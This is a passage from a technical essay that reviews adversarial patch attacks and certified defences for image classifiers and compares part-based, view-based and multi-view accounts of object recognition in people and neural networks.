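Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 14 points but lowered accuracy under Sparse-RS by 7 points. A likely reason is that an entry specific to the "70" sign helps to tell signs apart but also gives the attacker something small to imitate. The version with 93% clean accuracy beats the adversarially trained network by only about three points under Sparse-RS, which is within the margin of error, but it leads by 14 points under TPA. Putting an ordinary network first also lets an attacker bypass the CompositionalNet, because a patch that makes the first network wrong with more than 95% confidence settles the label before the CompositionalNet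 runs.

Some attacks succeeded even though the model had located the patch, because the patch hid a digit needed to identify the sign and ignoring the patch could not recover that digit.

### Why a CompositionalNet should resist patches

Cosgrove and colleagues do not explain the robustness mathematically, but the model's equations suggest an explanation. The argument below is a deduction from those equations, not an experimental result.

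At each position, the log-likelihood of the feature vector under a dictionary entry is 30 times the cosine of the angle between them, minus a constant. Since the cosine lies between −1 and 1, this value can vary by at most 60. A template mixes the entries with weights that add up to 1, so its log-likelihood at one position has the same limits. An ordinary convolutional network has no such limit, so one extreme value can outweigh the rest of the image.

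The occluder term itself limits only what the true class can lose at a position. What a false class can gain is limited too, though, because the templates and the occluder model share one dictionary. Let A, B and O be the log-likelihoods of the true template, the false template and the occluder model at one position. Leaving out the fixed allowance for how common occlusion is,

max(B, O) − max(A, O) ≤ maxₖ log( αₖ / βₖ )

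where αₖ is the weight of entry k in the false template at that position and βₖ is its weight in the occluder model. Both likelihoods are weighted sums of the same terms, so their ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio of the weights. Suppose a bus template gives a wheel pattern a weight of 0.5 and the occluder model gives it 0.001. A perfect painted wheel then gains the bus at most log 500, or about 6.2.

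However, if the occluder model's weight for that pattern were one in ten billion, the limit would be about 22. Kortylewski and colleagues learned the occluder models from photographs without any of the target objects, so patterns such as wheels probably have very small weights in those models. The limit is therefore likely to be loosest for the patterns an attacker would most want to paint.

### How an attacker could get round it

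A small patch can also alter features at many positions. Each unit in the layer of VGG-16 that this CompositionalNet uses has a receptive field 100 pixels wide, and neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart, according to Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*. A patch p pixels wide can therefore reach up to ⌈(p + 99)/16⌉ positions in each direction. On a 224 by 224 image, where the layer has 14 by 14 positions, this gives:

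| Patch area | Patch width | Positions within reach | Share of all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 pixels | 8 × 8 = 64 | 33% |
| 2% | 32 pixels | 9 × 9 = 81 | 41% |
| 10% | 71 pixels | 11 × 11 = 121 | 62% |

Units respond much less to the edges of their receptive fields than to the centre, so the patch will barely affect some of these positions, but a guarantee has to allow for all of them. At 6.2 per position, a 1% patch could in principle shift the comparison between two classes by almost 400. Several small patches can reach more positions than one large patch of the same total area, which may be why eight patches did so much damage.

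The occluder term could also make the model look more robust than it is. Where the occluder fits better than both the true and the false template, both classes receive the occluder's score, so the difference between their scores is zero and stays zero when the patch changes slightly. An attacker who follows the gradient of that difference, or tries small random changes, can't tell from it how to improve the patch.

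An adaptive attack could optimise the patch on a copy of the model without the occluder term, then test it on the full model. Skipping a component in this way removed most of a capsule network's apparent robustness. An adaptive attack could also start from a picture of the false class's parts, arranged as they are in that class's template.

No white-box or adaptive patch attack on CompositionalNets appears to have been published. Sparse-RS, which fits the patch to each image and model, succeeded more than twice as often on vehicles as a single patch from TPA's ready-made textures. An attack with access to the gradients might succeed more often. The 18% success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a patch of that size can achieve.

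### PatchGuard: small receptive fields

Certified defences can be evaluated without finding the best attack. For each test image, a program checks a condition which guarantees that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer, whatever the patch's content and position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that pass this check, so it is a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack.

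Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) began *PatchGuard* by asking why small patches work so well. In a ResNet-50, each unit of the last layer has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, larger than the image. They made a separate prediction from the features at each position and placed a patch covering 3% of the image. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the share of positions with a wrong prediction rose from 15% to 56%. The patch also produced very large values for the false class, which dominated when the network averaged over positions, and the network misclassified 99% of the images.

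PatchGuard limits both effects. It uses a network called BagNet, which replaces many of ResNet's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so each position depends on a square of only 17 by 17 pixels. With neighbouring positions 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch reaches at most 6 by 6 of them. The defence then does the following for every class:

1. It sets negative evidence to zero, so that no position can count against the class.
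2. It slides a window, as large as the area a patch can reach, over the grid and finds where the evidence for the class is strongest.
3. It removes that window and adds up the rest.

The defence removes the window with the most evidence for each class, then chooses the class with the highest remaining total. If a patch adds enough evidence for "cat" to make its window the strongest, the defence removes that window. Otherwise, it removes another window with at least as much evidence. Either way, the remaining total for "cat" cannot exceed the evidence outside the patch.

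This gives the certificate. Suppose the image of a dog divides into five separate windows.

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for "dog" | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Evidence for "cat" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the patch is in window 1, it can lower the score for "dog" by at most 6. The defence then removes the strongest remaining window, worth 5, which leaves "dog" with 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. "Cat" can have at most the 4 points outside window 1, so "dog" wins. The program repeats this check for every other patch position and every other class.

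On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was only 54.6%, because a network limited to 17-pixel squares cannot use the arrangement of distant parts of an object.

### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks the image instead of the features, so it works with any classifier. It uses a set of square masks, usually 36, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, its formula gives masks 64 pixels wide.

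1. The defence classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that label.
2. If they differ, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the answer never changes, it returns that copy's label.
3. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The certificate requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. With 36 masks, that makes 666 combinations. If the classifier passes, no patch can make any of the three steps return a wrong label:

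- All 36 answers cannot agree on a wrong label, because one of the masks covers the patch and gives the right one.
- A copy with a wrong label cannot survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the answer.
- If the majority is wrong, the copy whose mask covers the patch differs from it. That copy passes the second round, so the defence returns the right label before it reaches the last step.

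With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the undefended network. It took about 0.67 seconds to classify an image, compared with 0.04 seconds for PatchGuard. Certified accuracy was 20.5% for a patch half as wide and half as high as the image.

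The guarantee holds only for patches that the masks can cover. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one square patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each. It was 68.2% against a single 1% square and 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of the same area.

The certificate uses robustness to occlusion to guarantee robustness to patches. The classifier has to recognise the object with up to 16% of the image hidden by two masks, wherever they fall. It does not need to identify the patch or detect anything suspicious.

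### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Most work on defending against adversarial patches still builds on PatchCleanser. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to multi-label images, calls it the state of the art for single-label images. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The table compares certified defences on ImageNet against a square patch covering about 2% of the image.

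| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard (2020) | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCleanser with better occlusion training (2023) | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| PatchCURE (2024) | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3 | 39.5 |

The table does not include the highest reported figure. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for the same patch size, with a clean accuracy of 84.5%. It uses one round of masks, placed so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions on the masked images differ and some class has exactly six votes, the defence returns that class.

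The proofs show that the masks cover every patch, but not that the vote then gives the right label. If a patch leaves the right label on seven masked copies (the six in which a mask covers it and one more) and exactly six other copies share a wrong label, the voting rule can return the wrong label. Such a patch may be hard to find, but a certificate has to rule it out. The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with the figures in the table, and 64.9% seems to be the best result with a complete proof. The method also needs more computation than a single round suggests, since its formula calls for 1,176 masks at this patch size.

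*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a gap in older certificates. PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean test images with known labels, but in use, nobody knows whether an incoming image already has a patch on it. One simple test certifies an image if every pair of masks leaves the network's prediction unchanged. This test always fails when a patch has caused a misclassification, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label and so changes the prediction.

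MRCert instead searches for one mask after which adding any three more masks doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet images with real adversarial patches 16 pixels wide. Of the images on which the patch fooled the undefended network, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1%, and PatchCURE none. But MRCert certifies fewer clean images at this patch size, 57.8% compared with PatchCURE's 63.5%. Its certificate guarantees only that the patch has not changed the answer, so MRCert can certify a wrong label if the network would have misclassified the clean image.

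Traffic signs are difficult for PatchCleanser too. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same German signs as Cosgrove and colleagues, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the signs with a normally trained ResNet-50 and 1.7% with a small convolutional network. The small network misclassified about 3% of signs with a single mask at the border, but 50–59% with a single mask over the centre. With that network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits.

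Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the small network. Clean accuracy with the defence fell by 2.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.6 for the small network. The retrained networks must be using what remains visible around the masks, but the researchers do not report how many of the certified images are speed-limit signs.

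### Limiting local evidence without parts

PatchGuard and PatchCleanser don't represent objects by their parts, but they provide guarantees against patches that nobody has produced for a part-based model. Both methods prevent any small region from deciding the label. PatchGuard discards the region with the strongest evidence, and PatchCleanser looks for a label that doesn't change under further masking. CompositionalNets also limit what each position can contribute, and this may explain their resistance to patches better than the fact that their dictionary entries resemble parts.

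Labelling an object's parts does not in itself limit how much of the image a patch can affect. If the part detector has a large receptive field, one patch can change part labels far away from it, and a label such as "bird's head" may then be enough to decide the class.

Parts could still help a classifier recognise the object from what the masks leave visible. This would be easy to test, because PatchCleanser accepts any classifier. A CompositionalNet could be put inside it and compared with a ResNet trained on the same masked images. Their certified accuracies would hold against every patch of the stated size, so the test would not require an adaptive attack. CompositionalNets might do well on vehicles, which they can recognise with most of the object hidden. They would probably do badly on Kassaw and colleagues' 23 classes, where an ordinary VGG beat them at every level of occlusion.

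The equations of a CompositionalNet could also yield a certificate directly. For each possible patch position, a program would add up the true class's lead over a false class at the positions the patch cannot reach, then subtract the most that the false class could gain at the others. With VGG-16's receptive fields, a 2% patch reaches up to 41% of the positions, so few images would probably pass. Smaller receptive fields would tighten the limit, but PatchGuard's results show how much they can reduce accuracy on clean images.

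All these methods rely on the attack being confined to one part of the image. If a perturbation were spread over the whole image, most of it would remain after any two masks were applied.

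## Changes of viewpoint

Turning an object changes almost every pixel of its image, so a defence that covers one region does not help. Biederman's theory predicts that people will still recognise the object easily as long as the new view shows the same geons in the same relations. Psychologists argued about this prediction through the 1990s.

### Experiments on rotated objects

In 1993 Biederman and Gerhardstein set three conditions for recognition to survive rotation in depth, which Peissig, Young and colleagues (2000), in *Seeing Things From a Different Angle*, restate:

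1. The object divides into geons.
2. Different objects have different geon descriptions.
3. Each object's description stays the same across the views in the test.

Biederman and Gerhardstein ran one experiment with ten line drawings of bent paper clips. The clips differed only in the angles between their segments, and people made so many errors when a clip was rotated that their response times meant little. The researchers then replaced the middle segment of each clip with a different geon, which made the clips look like charm bracelets. People studied one bracelet and then had to pick it out from others at rotations of up to 60°. Response times rose by only one second per 5,000° of rotation, or about 12 milliseconds for a 60° turn.

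In another experiment, people studied a single geon for 20 seconds and pressed a key whenever it appeared. They were about as fast when it had turned by 45° or 90° as when it had not turned. A third experiment used invented objects made of a central geon with others attached around it. Turning these objects by 45° slowed people more when it revealed new parts than when it did not, as the third condition implies.

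Michael Tarr, Heinrich Bülthoff and others defended a rival, view-based theory, in which people remember an object much as it looked when they learned it, and may store several views of it. A new view close to a stored one matches directly, but a more distant view needs a slower correction, such as mentally rotating the object. Recognition should therefore be slower for views further from the nearest familiar one, and improve as people learn more views. People show both effects when recognising plain bent paper clips.

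Tarr and Bülthoff objected to the charm bracelets because people who know the target and a small set of alternatives can look for the one distinguishing geon. Biederman and Bar designed their matching experiment partly to answer this. Their participants had no practice with the objects and could not predict which part would change, or how. Even so, rotation hardly affected how well they noticed nonaccidental changes, but it made metric changes very hard to detect.

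Researchers who held that recognition depends on viewpoint also found support in experiments with geons. In 1997 William Hayward and Tarr showed people two single-geon objects, one after the other, and asked whether they were the same. People were slower when the second was turned by 45°, and slower still when the turn substantially changed the object's outline. Tarr, Williams and colleagues (1998), in *Three-dimensional object recognition is viewpoint dependent*, used single geons in three different tasks and found that changing the viewpoint impaired performance in all of them. The table converts the slopes that Biederman and Bar list into the time a 90° turn would add.

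| Experiment | Slope | Added time for 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Tarr and colleagues, naming a geon | 750° per second | 120 ms |
| Tarr and colleagues, matching to a studied geon | 3,600° per second | 25 ms |
| Biederman and Gerhardstein, some experiments | 5,000° per second, or no slope | 18 ms or less |

Biederman and Bar suspected that much of the remaining drop in performance after rotation had nothing to do with stored views. Some images required people to judge whether one short contour was straight or slightly curved, which is harder from some angles than from others. The matching task also exaggerated the effect of rotation. If the second picture is identical to the first and in the same place, nothing on the screen has changed, so people can answer "same" without recognising anything, and their responses on unrotated trials are too fast. In an earlier experiment, Biederman and Bar had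 moved the second picture to a different place on every trial, and the apparent drop in performance shrank.

Hayward and a colleague found that people still recognised objects less well from a new angle when the picture had also been moved. Biederman and Bar (2000), in *Differing views on views*, replied that this experiment did not test unmoved pictures for comparison, so it could not show whether moving them had reduced the drop in performance. They also pointed out that the drop often gets smaller again between 90° and 180° for symmetrical objects, whose opposite side views show the same parts. This is hard to explain if the drop depends on the angle alone.

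Peissig, Biederman and colleagues trained pigeons to respond to one view of a single geon and then tested other views. The birds recognised the geon at most rotations but did better with the view they had learned than with most others. The researchers called the results partly consistent with both theories and partly a problem for both.

### Where the two sides ended up

By 2001 both sides had conceded some points. Biederman accepted that rotating objects often impairs recognition slightly, even when geons distinguish them, and that some memory tied to a particular orientation might be the cause. Hayward and Tarr had stopped attributing the impairment to mental rotation, and no longer claimed that its size depends directly on how far the object is turned. Newer view-based models had also replaced rigid templates with features that tolerate changes in position and size.

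Part of the remaining disagreement was about what a theory of recognition should explain. Tarr and Vuong write in *Visual Object Recognition* that Biederman's side concentrated on the name that first comes to mind, such as "bear", while the view-based side wanted one account that also covered telling a grizzly from a brown bear, or recognising one particular bear. Distinctive geons are usually available for the initial naming, but often not for recognising an individual.

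According to the abstract of *Whatever happened to object-centered representations?* (2012), theorists have rejected viewer-independent descriptions in favour of ones tied to the viewer's perspective. This counts more against David Marr, whose approach the article discusses, than against Biederman. Marr wanted the visual system to compute a description of the object that does not vary with the image. Biederman never expected one description to cover every view, and accepted that someone who has seen only the front of a house must still learn what the back looks like.

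According to the website of Sinauer's textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, neither camp is likely to turn out to be completely right or wrong. The experiments fit that view better than they fit either camp's. Rotation impairs recognition slightly when objects differ in their geons, and severely when they differ only in measurements.

### A network that matches people across viewpoints

In 2026 a network equalled people for the first time on a broad test of matching objects across viewpoints, and that network has no explicit vocabulary of parts. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced the test, called MOCHI, in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*. It has over 2,000 sets of three images, in which two images show the same object from different viewpoints and the third shows another object. In most versions of the task, the observer picks the odd one out.

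The images come from four collections:

- colour photographs of everyday objects and of invented figures called greebles;
- grey animals, chairs, planes and faces pasted onto unrelated backgrounds;
- untextured 3D models, with both objects always from the same class, such as two lamps;
- abstract shapes generated by a program.

More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials. Scores run from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), so with three images to choose from, a score of 78 means about 85% correct. The 2024 results came from a small classifier trained to judge "same" or "different" from each network's features. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) used no extra training and a somewhat smaller set of human data.

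| | 2024 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 78.9 |
| VGGT | – | 83.0 |
| DINOv2, giant | 44 | – |
| DINOv2, large | 40 | 28.5 |
| CLIP, largest version | 33 | – |
| MAE, largest version | −6 | – |

VGGT's lead over people is not statistically significant, but it scores far higher than DINOv2. Giving DINOv2 thirteen times as many weights raised its score only modestly, from about 32 to 44.

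VGGT is a transformer that takes several images of one scene from different positions and learns to predict where each camera was and the depth at every pixel. Bonnen and colleagues compare these training signals to what people get from having two eyes and sensing their own movement. The comparison is loose, because VGGT learns from direct depth measurements and from camera positions in a shared coordinate system.

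It also learns how far to trust each depth estimate. Leaving out a term for smoothness, the loss at one pixel is

L = c · e − α · log c

where e is the error in the estimated depth, c is the confidence that the network assigns, and α is a constant. A high confidence multiplies the penalty for an error, while a low one incurs a penalty of its own. For a given expected error, the loss is smallest when c = α/e, so if the expected error doubles, the best confidence halves.

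Bonnen and colleagues used this confidence to find the odd object. Two views of the same object help VGGT work out the object's depth, but views of different objects do not fit together, which should lower VGGT's confidence. The researchers gave VGGT each pair of images and averaged its confidence over the pixels. Each image's score is the average for the two pairs that include it, and the method picks the image with the lowest score. If the pairs score 8 for A with A′, 5 for A with B, and 4 for A′ with B, the images score 6.5 for A, 6 for A′ and 4.5 for B, so the method picks B.

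Trials that are hard for VGGT also tend to be hard for people. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT's confidence separated the odd object from the others. People were right 63.0% of the time in the least clear group and 92.5% in the clearest. People took longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers, by about 31 milliseconds per layer. Bonnen and colleagues warn that the match in timing may arise because some trials demand more computation, not because people and VGGT solve them in the same way.

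The comparison with DINOv2 somewhat favours VGGT. DINOv2 processes each image separately, and the test then compares the resulting features. VGGT processes both images together and can match points between them, which is close to what it was trained to do. But VGGT starts from the features of DINOv2-large, so much of the improvement must come from its later layers, which were trained on multiple views.

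Training on several views of a scene was not enough by itself, either. Bonnen and colleagues tested three other networks trained this way (DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3), and none reached the human level. The networks differ in design and training data, so the results do not show which factor made the difference.

### People need time

People do better than ordinary networks on this kind of task only when they have enough time to look. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including work by Ollikka and colleagues on objects in unusual poses, in which people who saw the images for less than a tenth of a second did about as well as networks. On MOCHI, people also spent longest on the trials that DINOv2 tended to get wrong. Eye tracking on the colour photographs showed that different people looked at the same few places, which DINOv2's attention predicted no better than chance.

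The theory of geons is mainly about the first, rapid classification of an object. Biederman's participants named drawings they saw for 100 milliseconds. In the MOCHI trials that Bonnen and colleagues analysed in 2026, people took three to four seconds on average and could look back and forth between the images. Their success probably depended on careful comparison as well as on whatever lets people name a chair at a glance.

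Many MOCHI trials also fail Biederman and Gerhardstein's second condition, because two lamps, or two similar greebles, may have the same geons and differ only in their proportions. DINOv2 was nearly as accurate as people in the easier trials with photographs, where the objects were dissimilar. It fell to chance on similar-looking everyday objects, while people remained fairly accurate. The largest gaps between people and DINOv2 are therefore not clear evidence that people recognise objects by their geons, because some occur with objects that geons may not distinguish.

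### Polyhedra

Michalkiewicz, Sokhal and colleagues (2025) built *GIQ*, a harder test of geometry, from 224 polyhedra (solids with flat faces), ranging from the cube to star shapes with dozens of intersecting faces. They rendered each solid from 20 viewpoints and photographed paper models of many of them, indoors and outdoors.

One task is to judge whether two images show the same solid after a rotation. On randomly chosen pairs of renderings, networks with a small trained classifier on top were right 93–98% of the time. On pairs chosen to look alike, with one rendering and one photograph, the best network (SigLIP) scored 69% and DINOv2 scored 67%, where guessing gives 50%. Most others scored little or no higher than 60%. Forty-two people, given up to 30 seconds per pair, averaged 68% on these hard pairs. This is slightly below SigLIP's score, but 68% of the participants beat SigLIP, and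 the best reached 90%.

In another task, the model has to name the solid. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested four vision-language models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high. The o3 model named all five Platonic solids correctly, but all four models scored below 20% on some other families of solids whose faces are simple polygons. Showing three views instead of one hardly helped. The models' explanations included basic errors, such as reporting hexagons on a solid that had none or mistaking a dented solid for a convex one.

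These low scores partly reflect vocabulary, since few people could name many of the 92 shapes in one family, the Johnson solids. The researchers did not give people the naming task, so its results cannot show how far the models fall short of human ability. The descriptive errors are better evidence of a weakness in geometry, although stronger models have since replaced all four models.

The reconstruction results are more relevant to geons, because a cube is a brick, one of the simplest geons. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked three programs to build a 3D model from a single image. One, Shap-E, succeeded with a rendered cube but failed badly with a photographed one. Another, Stable Fast 3D, often got the front of a solid right but the sides and back wrong. Although the programs had learned from large collections of 3D objects, they could not reliably reconstruct a cube. Stable Fast 3D uses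 DINOv2 to process the image, and DINOv2's features were among the best in GIQ for detecting a solid's symmetries. A network can evidently hold useful information about a shape even if it cannot reconstruct the whole solid.

However, GIQ is not a fair test of recognition by geons. A convex polyhedron has no concavities, so it counts as a single part in Biederman's theory. Two nearly round solids with different numbers of faces would have much the same description. The theory therefore predicts that people would find them hard to match after a rotation, which fits people's modest average on the hard pairs.

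### Storing views or storing a surface

CompositionalNets compare a new image with four stored templates per class, each recording where patterns appear in images from roughly one viewpoint. In this respect they are closer to Tarr and Bülthoff's theory than to Biederman's.

If such a model's four car templates were spread evenly around the car, each would have to cover 90° of rotation. A wheel moves across the image within that range, so the template has to divide its weight among several positions. If a weight of 0.5 at one position becomes 0.1 at each of five, the log-likelihood of even a perfectly visible wheel falls by log 5, or about 1.6. More templates would reduce the loss, but each needs training images from its own range of views. A car seen from directly above would match none of the templates if all the training images were taken from street level.

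A mesh-based model instead stores one surface in three dimensions. The surface is a mesh of points, sometimes only a rough box around the object, and each point j has its own feature vector θⱼ, which describes what a network should detect there. To test a viewpoint v, the program calculates where each visible point would appear in the image and compares the features:

score(v) = Σⱼ max( log p(f at the position of j | θⱼ), log p(f | occluder) )

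The program then searches for the viewpoint with the highest score. The occluder term works as it does in a CompositionalNet. With one mesh, the program can predict where the wheels should be from an angle missing from the training images.

The method depends on features that stay similar as the object turns. If the feature for a headlight changes greatly between front and side views, even a correct mesh will match badly. The search can also settle on the wrong viewpoint, especially when an occluder hides the parts that distinguish the front from the back. The model describes the object in three dimensions, but it doesn't record which points form a part, such as a cylinder, or that one solid sits on top of another.

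### Viewpoints chosen by an attacker

MOCHI and GIQ use viewpoints sampled at random or spread around the object, so their averages do not measure performance on the worst view an attacker could find. An attacker who can only turn the object on a turntable can search for that view with 72 pictures, one every 5°, and without the model's gradients. A search over all six numbers that describe the camera's position and rotation is larger, but still far smaller than one over 150,528 pixel values.

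Ruan and colleagues turned this search into a defence by applying adversarial training to viewpoints. As with pixel perturbations, the training covers only the changes that the search can find.

Biederman and Gerhardstein's conditions suggest that an attacker should look for views that break them. Turning a mug until its handle is hidden breaks the third condition, because the description loses a part. It may also break the second, because what remains could equally be a tin can. A classifier that used geons perfectly would fail on such a view, and so would a person who saw only that view.

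An attacker who can choose any viewpoint can make any classifier fail on some objects. A fair test should therefore allow only views from which people can name the object. Errors on these views would be comparable to those caused by small pixel perturbations, which also fool a network but not a person, and the error rate would measure a real weakness.

### Whether geons are necessary

The experiments on people strongly support part of Biederman's claim. Objects are much easier to recognise from a new angle when they have features that rotation does not change, and Biederman notes that even researchers who favour view-based models find that rotation impairs recognition less when objects have distinctive geons. But such features need not belong to an explicit list of solids and relations. A view-based model could store "curved contour here" and gain some of the same advantage.

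Biederman answered that someone seeing an object for the first time cannot know which feature will later distinguish it, so the visual system needs a good general description, which he thought parts and their relations provide. VGGT does not really test this argument because it receives both images at once and needs no memory of the first, whereas Biederman and Bar's participants had to compare the second object with one that had already disappeared.

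Like those participants, a classifier must compare a new image with something learned earlier. VGGT does not label objects. One could use it to label them by comparing each new image with stored, labelled images, but the result would be a view-based system with a particularly good way of comparing views.

VGGT can match unfamiliar objects from different angles as accurately as people, even though nobody gave it geons, part labels or rules about how parts fit together. It may still have learned something like parts. When Bonnen and colleagues picked a point on one image of a chair, the attention in VGGT's middle layers went to the same place on the chair in the other image. But they chose the points by hand and showed only a few examples, and matching points between images is not the same as identifying parts.

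Testing VGGT on Biederman and Bar's objects would be more informative. If VGGT, like people, detected a change from a straight to a curved axis after rotation but missed a change in length, it would have learned from many views to favour nonaccidental properties. If it detected both changes equally well, it would match people's accuracy in a different way, and designers would have less reason to build geons in.

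A defence against attacks needs more than tolerance of new viewpoints. Yamada and colleagues' networks learned to reconstruct geons from other viewpoints, but had no resistance to pixel perturbations until they were also trained adversarially. VGGT's score on MOCHI was measured on unaltered images. An attacker could make VGGT choose the wrong object, without changing the viewpoint, by lowering its confidence on the matching pair.

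## Where the human evidence does not carry over to networks

The case for building parts into classifiers relies on human vision. People recognise objects by their parts, and the attacks that fool networks hardly affect people, so a network that recognised objects by their parts should also be hard to fool.

The conclusion depends on two more premises. First, people's resistance would have to come from recognising objects by their parts, and not from something else about people, such as eye movements or years of experience. Second, ordinary networks would have to lack the ability that protects people. If some networks already use the shape cues in Biederman's theory and attackers can still fool them, those cues are probably not enough to protect a network.

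### Polygons with missing corners

Biederman's participants made more errors at a glance when a drawing's corners were missing than when the middles of its lines were. Tang and Ley (2023), in *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, ran a similar test on networks with regular polygons, from triangles to octagons. Their program draws an outline and covers parts of it with white circles, centred either on the corners or on the midpoints of the sides. To erase a share p of a perimeter P with N sides, each circle has the radius

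r = p · P / (2N)

A square with sides of 100 pixels has a perimeter of 400 pixels. Four circles with a radius of 25 pixels erase half of it, whether they are centred on the corners or on the middles of the sides.

The networks were trained on ImageNet and then on complete polygons, which they classified almost perfectly. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18, averaged over the six shapes. Random guessing would give 17%.

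| Share of outline erased | Erased at the corners | Erased in the middle of the sides |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91 | 60 |
| 40% | 67 | 37 |
| 50% | 43 | 39 |
| 60% | 19 | 22 |
| 70% | 26 | 18 |

With up to 40% of the outline removed, ResNet-18 did much better when the corners were missing than when the middles of the sides were. With more than 40% removed, it put nearly every image into one or two classes. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, also did worse without the middles of the sides, while a vision transformer did about equally well in both cases. Pretraining ResNet-18 on computer-generated fractals instead of photographs widened the gap. With half the outline removed, this version scored 72% without corners and 36% without the middles of the sides.

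Tang and Ley call this the opposite of human behaviour, but they tested only networks on the polygons. Their human data came from Biederman's participants, who saw drawings of everyday objects for a tenth of a second. Those participants did well with either kind of gap when given three quarters of a second. A regular polygon also has no concavities, so its corners do not divide it into parts, and a person can name it by counting either corners or sides. The experiment does show that a network trained on complete outlines may fail to fill gaps that look trivial, but it is weaker evidence about whether networks find parts.

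### Objects that could not exist

A drawing of an impossible object, such as the Penrose triangle, makes sense piece by piece, but no solid could have that shape. An observer can notice this only by checking how the pieces fit together.

*A failure to learn object shape geometry* (Heinke, Wachman and colleagues, 2021) used 40 line drawings of possible solids and an impossible version of each, made by changing one detail. Twenty-four people saw each drawing for 2.5 seconds and classified 86.7% correctly as possible or impossible. The researchers also trained six convolutional networks on the task, each with and without pretraining on ImageNet. The best network classified 67.7% correctly.

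Even that score was partly due to a flaw in the drawings. The impossible objects were slightly smaller, which left about 10% more background around them. When Heinke and colleagues rescaled the drawings to remove most of the difference, the best network scored 54.5% and most of the others scored close to 50%, the score for guessing. The networks had apparently learned to judge size. People had also seen the uncorrected drawings, but they did just as well when the researchers left out the pairs with the largest differences.

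The networks were trained on only 64 drawings, which the program rotated, flipped and zoomed to produce 6,400 images. A reviewer asked for a control task to show that so few drawings were enough for the networks to learn a distinction that did not depend on overall shape. Heinke and colleagues replied that whether an object is impossible always depends on its overall shape, which is true, but the control task could have used a different distinction. They also argued that more training would make the comparison with people unfair, since people need none. But people have spent their lives looking at solid objects and at drawings of them. The networks were also old designs, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones can learn.

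In a newer experiment, reported in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) rendered 120,000 images of objects with the wrong texture. People were still much better than every network tested at naming the objects by shape. The gap was smaller when the images included shading and shadows as well as an outline. Shading helped people mainly with unusual viewpoints, where an outline can be ambiguous, but it helped networks most with ordinary viewpoints. Baker and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out the object's three-dimensional shape, while networks treat it as another surface pattern.

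### The same pieces in a different arrangement

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, it worked on both arrangements of the patches, making one look more like a wolf and the other more like an elephant, and combined the two corrections.

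A network earns a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly:

score = (pairs with both pictures right) / (all pairs)

A network that recognised a wolf's fur in the patches but ignored their positions would label both images "wolf" and score zero. With nine categories, random guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

Earlier tests of arrangement were cruder. Nicholas Baker and James Elder, for example, cut silhouettes across the middle and flipped the lower half, and concluded that deep networks fail to capture how people perceive whole shapes. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical object leaves it unchanged. The test Doshi and colleagues use also needs no special training, so it measures what a network has already learned.

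They tested 86 networks. The table shows a few of the scores.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Anagram score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 55.1 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captioned images | 75.0 | 77.8 |

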